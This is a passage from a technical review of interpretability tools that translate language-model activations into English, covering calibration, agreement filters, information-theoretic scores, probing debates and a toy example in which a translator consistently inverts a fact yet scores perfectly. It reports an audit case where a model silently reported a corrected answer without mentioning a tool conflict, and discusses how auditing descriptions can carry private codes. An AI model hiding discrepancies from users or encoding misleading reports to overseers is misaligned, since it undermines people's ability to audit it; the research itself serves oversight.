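The probabilities the oracles gave the five labels carried some information about their own reliability. "Very high" was nearly always the most likely label, but its probability tended to be higher after right answers. A written reply doesn't show this variation because it gives only the most likely label. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the oracles' habit of answering "very high" to chat training, which pushes models toward stating high confidence whatever the activation contains.

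Chat training may not be the whole explanation, because ordinary chat models can do better. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate its answers to trivia questions by choosing from a set of confidence classes, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. When the researchers replaced the activation just after a high-confidence answer with the one from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The model had apparently assessed its answer before it had to give a rating.

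The Gemma-3-27B oracle, by contrast, scored only 0.531 with its written number. The comparison is loose because the tasks and formats differ, but oracle training plausibly makes the problem worse because it rewards an answer in every example. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* proposes training oracles explicitly for calibration, so that they express uncertainty instead of giving a vague or invented answer.

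### A bad cutoff can hide a good signal

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports poor results for the released oracles, including near-chance accuracy at detecting sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues traced much of this to calibration. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is another name for the AUROC.)

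Both numbers can be right because accuracy depends on a cutoff and AUC does not. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of about 30% when a reply is sycophantic and about 10% when it isn't. It will answer "no" every time, because "no" is always more likely, and on a balanced test it will be right half the time. Yet it gives "yes" a higher probability for every sycophantic reply than for any other reply, so its AUC is 1. Moving the cutoff from 50% to 20% would make all its answers correct. The real oracles were similarly biased toward "no". Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes/no questions, partly because it changes much less than accuracy when someone rewords the question.

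A high AUC is no evidence of calibration, because halving every confidence would leave the AUC unchanged. The auditor also needs labelled examples to find the right cutoff. A high AUC doesn't help someone who reads only the oracle's "no" and not its confidence.

Bauer and colleagues also used agreement as a filter on the secret-word task. They took ten samples per question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Unfiltered answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 items, an auditor would keep about 183 right answers and discard roughly 280, along with more than 500 wrong ones. The filter is therefore useful for finding a few reliable leads, but unsuitable for an auditor who must not miss a hidden fact.

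### Claims that recur across neighboring tokens

NLA descriptions contain many claims and no single answer word, so counting identical answers doesn't work for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text, split the final description into claims, and counted how many of the nine earlier descriptions contained each claim. Claims that recurred were more often true.

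This result supports their advice to trust repeated content more, but it covers only claims about the input text, and they present the advice as a rule of thumb. They also found that broad claims about a text's theme are true more often than claims about specific details. A theme lasts for many tokens while a quoted phrase may not, so trusting repeated content may work partly because it favors broad claims.

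Judging claims by whether they recur across tokens would also count against a true report of something brief. In one audit case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy at that moment and had not planned to deceive. A filter that kept only recurring claims would have removed these references.

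### Agreement on the same mistake

Samples from one oracle share its biases, so agreement among twenty of them is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent witnesses. Suppose an oracle answers "moon" 85% of the time for any activation related to night. About 17 of 20 samples will be "moon", whatever the secret word is. Drawing more samples would measure the 85% more precisely but wouldn't make the answer more likely to be right.

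Ordinary language models show the same pattern. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined cases where repeated samples agree on a wrong answer. A simple model that draws each sample independently from the same preferences reproduced over 80% of the measured agreement on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An attractive wrong option is enough to produce a consensus. Adding other models may not help, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors among language-model judges from different families and providers.

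Verbalizers can acquire such habits in training. After its warm start, Zhang and Turner's verbalizer ended every description with the planted sentence about Carthage, so that sentence would have passed any test of agreement or recurrence. Bauer and colleagues suggest creating new training questions from topics on which many NLA descriptions of one activation agree. If the agreement came from a habit, training on those questions would reinforce the habit.

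### The need for known answers

Calibration is a match between confidence and the truth, so checking it requires knowing the truth in at least some cases. Torrielli and colleagues tested how well a correction learned from known cases works on new ones. On Qwen3-8B, they fitted a two-parameter curve to the log probabilities. When the fitting and test data shared the same secret words, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.258 to 0.018. When they fitted the curve on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. For agreement at the default temperature, the same kind of correction raised the error on new words from 0.061 to 0.094. Corrections transferred much better on Qwen3.6-27B.

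This is partly because some words are much harder to identify than others. When answers were sampled, the Qwen3-8B oracle identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time, while the Gemma-2-9B oracle never identified "wave" or "song".

An auditor needs calibration to transfer much further than from one noun to another. Claims about the input text are easy to label, but an auditor wants to know about a model's purposes and suspicions, for which nobody has labels. A verbalizer could be calibrated on claims about the text and still be badly overconfident about purposes and suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim calibration for their own measure of how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

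Torrielli and colleagues reply that an auditor without candidates or labels mainly needs a good order in which to check claims by hand. Log probability and agreement provide one without labels, with an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every oracle. This is a reasonable defense of confidence scores, but it abandons the idea that claims given 80% confidence should be true 80% of the time.

### Calibration by saying little

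A verbalizer can also become calibrated without getting better at reading activations, by attaching the same confidence to every claim, as verbalizer A does. Torrielli and colleagues always report the AUROC beside the ECE because the AUROC detects this.

A verbalizer that retreats to safe claims, as D does, is harder to detect. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded factual accuracy throughout NLA training, the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. Proper scoring doesn't discourage this, because it scores the confidence in a claim and ignores how informative the claim is.

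## The view that truthfulness is a matter of information conveyed

Under the information criterion, a verbalizer that describes every activation as "this is some text" scores zero, because its descriptions don't reduce a reader's uncertainty.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) defines the informativeness of a description as −log₂ μ, where μ is the fraction of all activations the description is true of. "This is some text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is 0 bits. A description that is true of one activation in 1,024 has an informativeness of 10 bits. The ideal verbalizer would pick the most informative true description.

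Applying this formula requires knowing which activations a description is true of. Researchers can estimate other information-theoretic measures from activations and descriptions alone. That makes these measures practical, but it also means they don't depend on whether the descriptions are true.

### Entropy and mutual information

If X has possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

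H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and an outcome known in advance has 0 bits. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an activation h and a description z,

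I(h; z) = H(h) − H(h | z)

where H(h | z) is the average entropy that remains once a reader has the description. If an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors, and the description always narrows them down to two, the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Because this is an average over many descriptions, a verbalizer with a high score can still write a worthless description of a particular activation.

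### Why reconstruction training raises a bound on information

Nobody can calculate I(h; z) exactly for real activations, because that would take the probability of every possible activation given every possible description. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, derived a lower bound that avoids the problem. Let p(h | z) be the true probability of an activation given a description, and let q(h | z) be any approximation to it. The average of log p(h | z) − log q(h | z) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so

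E log p(h | z) ≥ E log q(h | z)

The left side equals −H(h | z). Adding H(h) to both sides gives the bound:

I(h; z) ≥ H(h) + E log q(h | z)

H(h) depends only on the target model and the texts it processes, so training can raise the bound only through the last term. Now suppose that q is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centered on the reconstructor's prediction R(z), with the same fixed variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Then

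log q(h | z) = −‖h − R(z)‖² / 2σ² − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The final term is constant, so raising the bound means lowering the average squared distance between h and R(z), which is what NLA training does. Barber and Agakov's procedure also resembles NLA training because it improves the encoder and decoder in turn, holding the other fixed each time.

This derivation is the best theoretical argument for reconstruction training. It explains why a lower error guarantees that the descriptions carry at least a certain amount of information. It also supports using the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to measure how much information a description preserves, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* does.

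However, Barber and Agakov themselves call squared-error training a sub-optimal special case. In their example, an encoder must reduce each point in a set of points in a plane to one number. Minimizing squared error projects the points onto the direction in which they vary most, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about which point a number came from, while projecting onto the other axis would leave none.

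### What a score of 0.75 would cost in bits

Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits needed to keep an error below a given level. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies it to sparse autoencoders, using the number of bits to measure how short an explanation is and the error to measure how faithful it is. The same calculation can be done for an NLA.

Suppose that the coordinates of an activation were independent Gaussian variables, each with variance σ². Such a distribution is isotropic, which means that it has the same spread in every direction. Describing one coordinate with an average squared error of D then takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so σ²/D is 4 and each coordinate costs 1 bit. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B, whose released NLA has an FVE of about 0.75, have 3,584 coordinates. The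 total is

(3,584 / 2) × log₂ 4 = 3,584 bits

The descriptions are too short to carry that much. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released verbalizers write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so each token could carry at most about 17 bits, even if every token were equally likely at every position. At that rate, 150 tokens would carry less than 2,600 bits.

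Real English is much more predictable. Assuming 4 bits per token, an average description would carry 520 bits. For isotropic Gaussian activations, no reconstructor could then exceed an FVE of 0.18.

Real activations must therefore be far from isotropic Gaussian. Most of their variance may lie in relatively few directions, or only a limited set of patterns may occur. As an invented example, suppose that 100 directions share 90% of the variance evenly and the other 3,484 share the remaining 10%. A code could ignore those 3,484 directions and reach an FVE of 0.75 with about 130 bits, which fits easily into a short paragraph. Converting an FVE into bits therefore requires knowing how the activations are distributed.

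### Information that squared error cannot reward

The Gaussian bound also explains the blind spot that Lek and colleagues found in reconstruction training. In their example, an activation points up, down, left or right, and a description that rules out up and down conveys 1 bit but does not increase the verbalizer's reward.

For activations of length 1, the usual reward is equivalent to the log-probability of the activation under a distribution with a single peak in the direction of the prediction. Such a distribution can't represent "left or right", so the bound stays well below the true mutual information.

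Lek and colleagues repair this with a denoising reward. They mix the activation h with random noise ε,

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

and give the reconstructor both the noisy vector x and the description. The reconstructor has to work out which part of x is noise. The smaller its error, summed over many noise levels, the higher the verbalizer's reward.

In their illustration, the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy vector, rescaled for comparison, is at (0.55, 0.5), about as close to "up" as to "right". Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise at roughly (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description excludes "up", which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to 0.008. The noisy vector gives the reconstructor partial information about the activation, and the description resolves the remaining ambiguity.

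The reward must cover a range of noise levels because both extremes are uninformative. The reconstructor can recover the activation from x without the description when there is almost no noise, and it can only predict the average again when there is nothing but noise. For an ideal reconstructor, the total reduction in error across the range equals the information the description adds over that range. In the four-direction example, the reduction is about log 2 nats, which is the missing bit.

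Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models with this reward. The descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims than after ordinary training, but they were not clearly more useful. Classification accuracy was 80.3% against 79.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.8% against 84.2% for Gemma-3-12B, and 78.4% against 77.5% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Either the blind spot seldom matters for real activations, or these tests are too coarse to detect the difference.

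### The debate about probes

Researchers were already arguing over how to measure the information in activations when probes were the main tool. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned grammar from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

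On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2%. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task may reflect its greater capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang recommended using more selective probes.

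Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommended instead that researchers use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex it is. They treated probing as an estimate of the mutual information between activations and labels. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, by the same argument as Barber and Agakov's, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They also saw no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

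An awkward consequence of their argument is that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model. A model computes its activations from a sentence, and by the data-processing inequality, this computation cannot add information about the sentence's grammar. If every sentence also produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same would be true of many untrained networks.

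In practice they had to use imperfect probes. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In some of the others the estimate was lower than for fastText, which is impossible for true mutual information and must come from probes that learned imperfectly. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. (*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, from the same year, argues that their controls and Hewitt and Liang's are equivalent as long as the control is randomized.)

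*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had already proposed a way to measure that effort. Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without compression. They both train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the probe soon predicts well and later batches take few bits to send.

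They also used a method that counts the cost of sending the probe itself, with these results for ELMo:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight of them were more accurate on the random labels, but the real labels took fewer bits with all ten.

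Both approaches are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks. The second paper's probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into the model. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. A verbalizer could similarly do well by using only the input text, so Li and colleagues test whether the text alone would give the same answers.

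The data-processing inequality limits verbalizers too. An NLA's description depends on the target model only through the activation, and the activation depends on the transcript and the model's weights. Denamganaï proves that for any fact the transcript determines, the description contains no more information about it than the activation does, and the activation contains no more than the transcript. A description can add information only about the model's own processing. Even there, one activation doesn't determine what the model does next, because later layers also use activations at other positions.

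### Usable information

These limits apply to a reader with unlimited computing power. Someone with the transcript and the weights could in principle work out everything about a model's processing, but no auditor can do that by reading them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a particular kind of reader can compute.

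Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f takes x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available method:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. With a limited V, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but almost no usable information for someone who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, so usable information can violate the data-processing inequality.

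*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network can encode a property so nonlinearly that its activations contain a lot of information about it, but a simple reader can use very little of that information. A verbalizer could make such a property usable by describing it in English, even though the description adds no information in Shannon's sense. This seems the best answer to the complaint that a verbalizer only repeats what the input already contains.

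Information can also be lost at the last step, when the oracle writes its answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* examines oracles that, after fine-tuning, don't name a concept in their answers. Linear probes could still identify the concept from the oracles' hidden states, far above chance. The information had reached the oracles' later layers, but a person reading the answers couldn't use it.

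Xu and colleagues also prove that explained variance is a form of usable information. Their reader makes Gaussian predictions whose mean is a linear function of x and whose variance is fixed at ½ in every direction. For this reader, usable information in nats equals the FVE times the total variance. The same algebra works when a reconstructor supplies the mean. If activations have length 1, their total variance is at most 1, so an FVE of 0.75 corresponds to at most 0.75 nats, or about 1.1 bits. The isotropic calculation gave 3,584 bits for the same score. The difference comes entirely from what each calculation assumes about the spread of activations and errors.

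### Measuring information in nats

The hard-negative test of Lek and colleagues , with its questions about who lent a book to whom, comes close to measuring usable information in descriptions. A language model acts as the reader and chooses between two answers, using either the right description, z, or that of the similar text, z′. The score, which the researchers call hard-negative separation, is

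log [ p(y | z) / p(y | z′) ]

where y is the correct answer and p is the probability that the reader gives it. The ratios of 3.3 to 11 that the NLAs reached in training correspond to scores of 1.2–2.4 nats.

Lek and colleagues split the score into two parts. The gain compares the right description with no description, and the penalty compares no description with the wrong one. The gain rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, and the penalty from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Most of the score therefore comes from how much the wrong description misleads the reader.

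That is partly due to arithmetic. Without a description the reader is at chance, so the gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the penalty has no upper limit. A reader who assigns the correct answer a probability of 80% with the right description and 20% with the wrong one has a gain of 0.47 nats and a penalty of 0.92. But a larger penalty can also mean that the wrong descriptions have become more misleading, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge.

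The gain is the better estimate of usable information, because an auditor normally has the description of the right activation. Reconstruction training raised the gain from roughly 0.3–0.4 bits to 0.4–0.7, out of the 1 bit needed to settle each question. The descriptions still left this reader without a substantial part of the answer.

### A consistent lie conveys as much as the truth

Suppose that half of all activations encode a positive sentiment and half a negative one, and that a verbalizer always reports the opposite sentiment. Its descriptions convey 1 bit of information about the sentiment, the same as a truthful verbalizer's, because anyone who knows the rule can work out the actual sentiment. Mutual information depends on which descriptions go with which activations, not on what the words mean.

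Denamganaï turns this into a proof about NLAs. For any verbalizer, we can rewrite all of its descriptions by a consistent rule that keeps different texts different, and have the reconstructor reverse the rule before making its prediction. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the new descriptions at face value will believe different things about the model. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that such a reader will learn the truth. The same objection applies to the denoising reward, since its reconstructor could also reverse the rule.

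A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, because the warm start and the penalty on improbable wording keep the descriptions close to ordinary English. But partial reversals do occur. For example, Chalnev's verbalizer described Alice's apples as Sarah's marbles, and its descriptions still identified the right activations.

The objection also shows where Pimentel and colleagues' advice stops being useful. The most powerful reader gives the best estimate of how much information a description contains, but it will also learn to decode every systematic error, so the errors won't lower the score.

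### A reader who takes words literally

Defenders of the criterion can reply that usable information depends on the reader, and they can choose one who takes words at their ordinary meaning. Suppose this reader gives 90% probability to whatever sentiment the description states. A truthful description raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 90%, a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. The reversed description lowers it to 10%, a loss of 2.32 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative in this way for a single case, when the reader would have done better to ignore the text.

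For this to work, the reader must be fixed in advance so that it can't adapt to the verbalizer, for example a language model that has never trained on the verbalizer's output. Xu and colleagues' definition instead uses the best method in V. Because V always includes the option of ignoring the text, the average information under their definition is never negative. If V also includes methods that can learn to swap "positive" and "negative", the lie scores as high as the truth.

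Denamganaï ran a test of this kind on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and produced rivals by changing one or two of its claims. A judge had to rank the true account above its rivals, using only the NLA's description. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with shuffled descriptions, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the transcript instead of the description, it scored 92% to 100%.

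Scores for Qwen were between 58% and 74% when the task was only to recognize which conversation an account described. So the descriptions conveyed a good deal about which conversation the activation came from, but little that would help a literal reader reject a false account of that conversation.

Holding the reader fixed answers the objection about consistent lies, but scoring the reader's prediction then requires knowing the correct answer y, as checking calibration does. Information theory had seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Denamganaï could meet this requirement because every question could be answered from the transcripts.

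A literal reader can also learn something true from a false statement. The "Jeff" label in Huang and colleagues' system has positive usable information about the user's gender but negative usable information about the user's name, so only a question about the name would reveal the error.

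## A small numerical example in which the criteria disagree

If we know exactly what a toy activation contains, we can calculate how much the criteria disagree. The example below is invented, but researchers study interpretability tools in similar ways. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) built a toy model with known features and trained sparse autoencoders on it. When an autoencoder could use fewer features at a time than the toy model did, it reconstructed the data better than an autoencoder built from the true features.

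### The activation and the translators

Suppose that a target model's activation has only two coordinates:

h = (3t, f)

Here t is the topic of a conversation (+1 for medicine, −1 for law) and f is a fact about the user (+1 for an adult, −1 for a minor). Each value is equally likely, and t and f are independent, so the four possible activations are equally likely. The rest of the model uses only f, answering adults and refusing minors.

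The mean activation is (0, 0), and every activation has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10. The total variance is therefore 10, of which the topic contributes 9 and the fact 1. Always predicting the mean gives an average squared error of 10, so

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / 10

Five translators describe this activation. When an adult asks about medicine, they write the following:

- **A** states both truly: "The topic is medicine and the user is an adult."
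- **B** states only the topic: "The topic is medicine."
- **C** states the topic truly and tosses a coin to decide whether to write "adult" or "minor".
- **D** states the topic truly and always inverts the fact: "The topic is medicine and the user is a minor."
- **E** states the topic and gives even odds on the fact: "The topic is medicine, and the user is equally likely to be an adult or a minor."

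### Working out the scores

A literal reader believes each description and predicts 0 for any coordinate that it leaves open. This reader makes no error with A. With B and E, the prediction for f is off by 1, so the squared error is 1 and the FVE is 0.9. C is right half the time. When it is wrong, the reader predicts +1 instead of −1 or the reverse, which gives a squared error of 2² = 4. The average squared error for C is therefore 2, and the FVE is 0.8. D always gives a squared error of 4, so its FVE is 0.6.

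A jointly trained reader has learned which activations go with which descriptions, so its best prediction is the average of all the activations that could have produced the text. For A, B and E, this average equals the literal prediction. For C, the reader learns to treat "adult" and "minor" as noise and predicts 0 for the fact, which raises the FVE to 0.9. For D, it learns to swap the meanings of the two words and recovers the activation exactly.

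A and D each convey 2 bits because they identify one of four equally likely activations. B, C and E each leave two equally likely possibilities, so they convey 1 bit each.

The literal reader needs the fact to predict whether the model will answer or refuse. A always gives it correctly and D always incorrectly. The reader is right half the time with C, and has to guess with B and E.

For calibration, a plain statement counts as 100% confidence. C's statements about the user are right half the time and D's are never right, so neither translator is calibrated. The last column of the table gives the Brier score (0 is best) for claims about the user.

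| Translator | FVE, literal reader | FVE, jointly trained reader | Bits conveyed | Output predicted from a literal reading | Calibrated | Brier score, fact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both true | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| B: topic only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | Yes | No claim |
| C: fact by coin toss | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | No | 0.5 |
| D: fact inverted | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0% | No | 1 |
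| E: even odds on the fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

### Truth and inversion

A and D get the same FVE from a jointly trained reader and convey the same number of bits, but a literal reader learns the truth from A and something false about every user from D. D is a very simple private code and a special case of the relabelling in Denamganaï's proof.

Altering one claim and measuring the reconstruction again would not distinguish D's false claim from A's true one. Swapping "adult" and "minor" in a description by either D or A lowers the trained reader's FVE from 1 to 0.6, so the claim is grounded in both cases.

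Replacing the trained reader with the literal one does separate D from A, since it lowers D's score by 0.4 and leaves A's unchanged. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a similar comparison to look for private codes, with a separately trained reconstructor in place of the literal reader. But a drop doesn't prove there is a code. C's score also falls by 0.1, because its trained reader had learned to ignore the coin toss and the literal reader treats it as true.

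Steering with an edited description would also show that D swaps "minor" and "adult". Suppose the activation is (3, 1), so the model answers, and D has written "minor". An auditor changes the word to "adult" and uses the trained reader to turn both texts into vectors. This reader decodes "minor" as +1 and "adult" as −1, so the difference between the vectors is (0, −2). Adding it to the activation gives (3, −1), and the model refuses because it now treats the user as a minor, although the edit was toward "adult". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a real experiment, the model's answers moved in the direction the words implied, which is evidence that their verbalizer and reconstructor had not swapped those two meanings.

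D's 0% is also more useful to an auditor than C's 50%. Anyone who compares D's descriptions with the model's behavior a few times will notice that they are always wrong about the user, and can then reverse them. No such correction works for C, because its statements about the user contain no information.

### Guessing and silence

B, C and E convey the same information, have the same FVE under the jointly trained reader, and let a literal reader predict the output equally well. By these measures, inventing a fact is no worse than leaving it out. Only the literal reader's FVE and the calibration results count against C.

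The example can be extended to translators that guess better or worse than a coin. Let p be the probability that the statement about the user is right, so that p is 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. The literal reader's average error is 4(1 − p), which gives

FVE (literal) = 0.6 + 0.4p

The trained reader discounts the statement according to its reliability. It predicts the stated value multiplied by 2p − 1, which gives

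FVE (trained) = 0.9 + 0.1(2p − 1)²

Leaving the fact out gives an FVE of 0.9 with either reader. Stating it helps the literal reader only if p is above 0.75, but helps the trained reader at any p except 0.5, where it has no effect. If the translator is right 60% of the time, stating the guess as fact lowers the literal reader's FVE to 0.84 but raises the trained reader's to 0.904. Reconstruction training would thus reward a confident statement that makes a literal reader's reconstruction worse. This may help explain why Lek and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative and less well supported in the same training runs.

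Stating a calibrated confidence removes the conflict. If the description gives a 60% probability that the user is an adult, and such statements are right 60% of the time, the literal reader can discount the claim as much as the trained reader does, and both reach 0.904.

None of the columns shows whether B or E is better, except that E made a claim that can be scored. A person might still prefer E because it raises a question that B doesn't. But E's sentence is true only as a report of the translator's own uncertainty. It would be false as a claim about the activation, because the second coordinate specifies whether the user is an adult.

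### Variance and importance

B misses the fact, which is the only thing that affects the output, but still gets an FVE of 0.9 because the topic has nine times the variance of the fact. A translator that stated only the fact would get an FVE of 0.1 with either reader. It would also convey 1 bit, and a literal reader could use it to predict the output every time.

A third description could say only that the user is either an adult asking about medicine or a minor asking about law. This also conveys 1 bit, but the two remaining activations, (3, 1) and (−3, −1), average to zero, so the FVE is 0. Lek and colleagues identified this blind spot. The three descriptions are all true and convey the same amount of information, but they score 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the one that predicts the model's behavior scores 0.1.

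If a translator had room for only one of these statements, reconstruction training would favor the one about the topic. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that something like this happens late in NLA training, when the text can't fit every detail.

A ratio of nine to one is plausible. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It classified both perfectly on new data, and its last layer used them in the same way. But in the layer before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one only around 5%. This gap arose partly because the network learned the simple feature first, and training it on the complex feature first narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns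 that autoencoders trained on squared error will favor high-variance features and may neglect others that matter to the computation.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found a starker case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two directions hold 90% of the variance in its final layer but contribute almost nothing to its next-token predictions. To test this causally, Quemy added vectors of equal length in different directions and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. The change was 6.0 nats on average for directions chosen for their effect on the output, 0.56 for random directions, and 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance.

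By contrast, Quemy found the variance spread over many more directions in the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, although Qwen models concentrate it in one direction at a middle layer. How poorly FVE measures importance therefore depends on the model and the layer.

Similar results exist for images. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) compared classifiers trained on the high-variance components of images with classifiers trained on the low-variance components. The latter were more accurate, even though reconstruction training learns the high-variance components first.

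### Adding a false cause

Now suppose A ends every description with "The topic decides the output." This sentence is false because only the fact about the user affects whether the model answers.

The literal reader's FVE stays at 1 because the sentence is about how later layers use the activation, which gives no reason to change the prediction (3t, f). The trained reader's FVE also stays at 1, and the description still conveys 2 bits, because a sentence that accompanies every activation carries no information about any of them. Replacing "topic" with "fact" would make the sentence true and leave all three scores unchanged.

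Šekrst and Geld describe this problem using the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive when the person would not hold it if it were false. Someone who believes a causal claim because the description reconstructs the activations well has an insensitive belief, since a false claim could have scored just as well.

In practice, reconstruction training might remove the sentence, as it removed the planted remark about Carthage in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. But the training discourages any words that don't help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, so it would just as readily remove "The fact decides the output".

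An auditor with suitable data can refute the false sentence by checking it against the model's behavior. Someone who believed the sentence might expect the model to answer medical questions and refuse legal ones. Because t and f are independent, this prediction would be right only half the time, and a few dozen transcripts would show the mistake.

But suppose that in every transcript the auditor has, the adults ask about medicine and the minors about law. Then t always equals f, and predicting from the topic is right 100% of the time. The auditor can't show that the sentence is false by comparing descriptions, activations and outputs in these transcripts, only by intervening on t. If the auditor changes (3, 1) to (−3, 1), the model still answers, so the topic does not decide the output. Changing it to (3, −1) instead makes the model refuse. The auditor could also change t through the prompt,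 by having an adult ask about law, as long as the new prompt changes nothing else that matters.

The activation (−3, 1) never occurs in the auditor's transcripts, but this doesn't matter here because the rest of the model uses only the second coordinate.

### What the example leaves out

The literal reader has a dictionary that assigns a coordinate and a value to every word. No such dictionary exists for a real activation, so any substitute for the literal reader must be another trained model with errors of its own. Real features also overlap, and a model may store the same fact in several places.

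All four activations have the same length, so nothing is lost here when NLAs discard differences in length by scaling. But the reconstructors that Lek and colleagues describe must also output vectors of fixed length, so they can't predict 0 for the fact without lengthening the topic coordinate. This constraint would lower B's best score from 0.9 to 0.897.

The example also leaves out the warm start and the penalty on improbable wording, which make a complete reversal like D's unlikely. It doesn't show how often high reconstruction scores and systematic falsehood occur together. Denamganaï acknowledges the same limit in his proof, which doesn't rule out a correlation between reconstruction and truthfulness among the NLAs that training actually produces.

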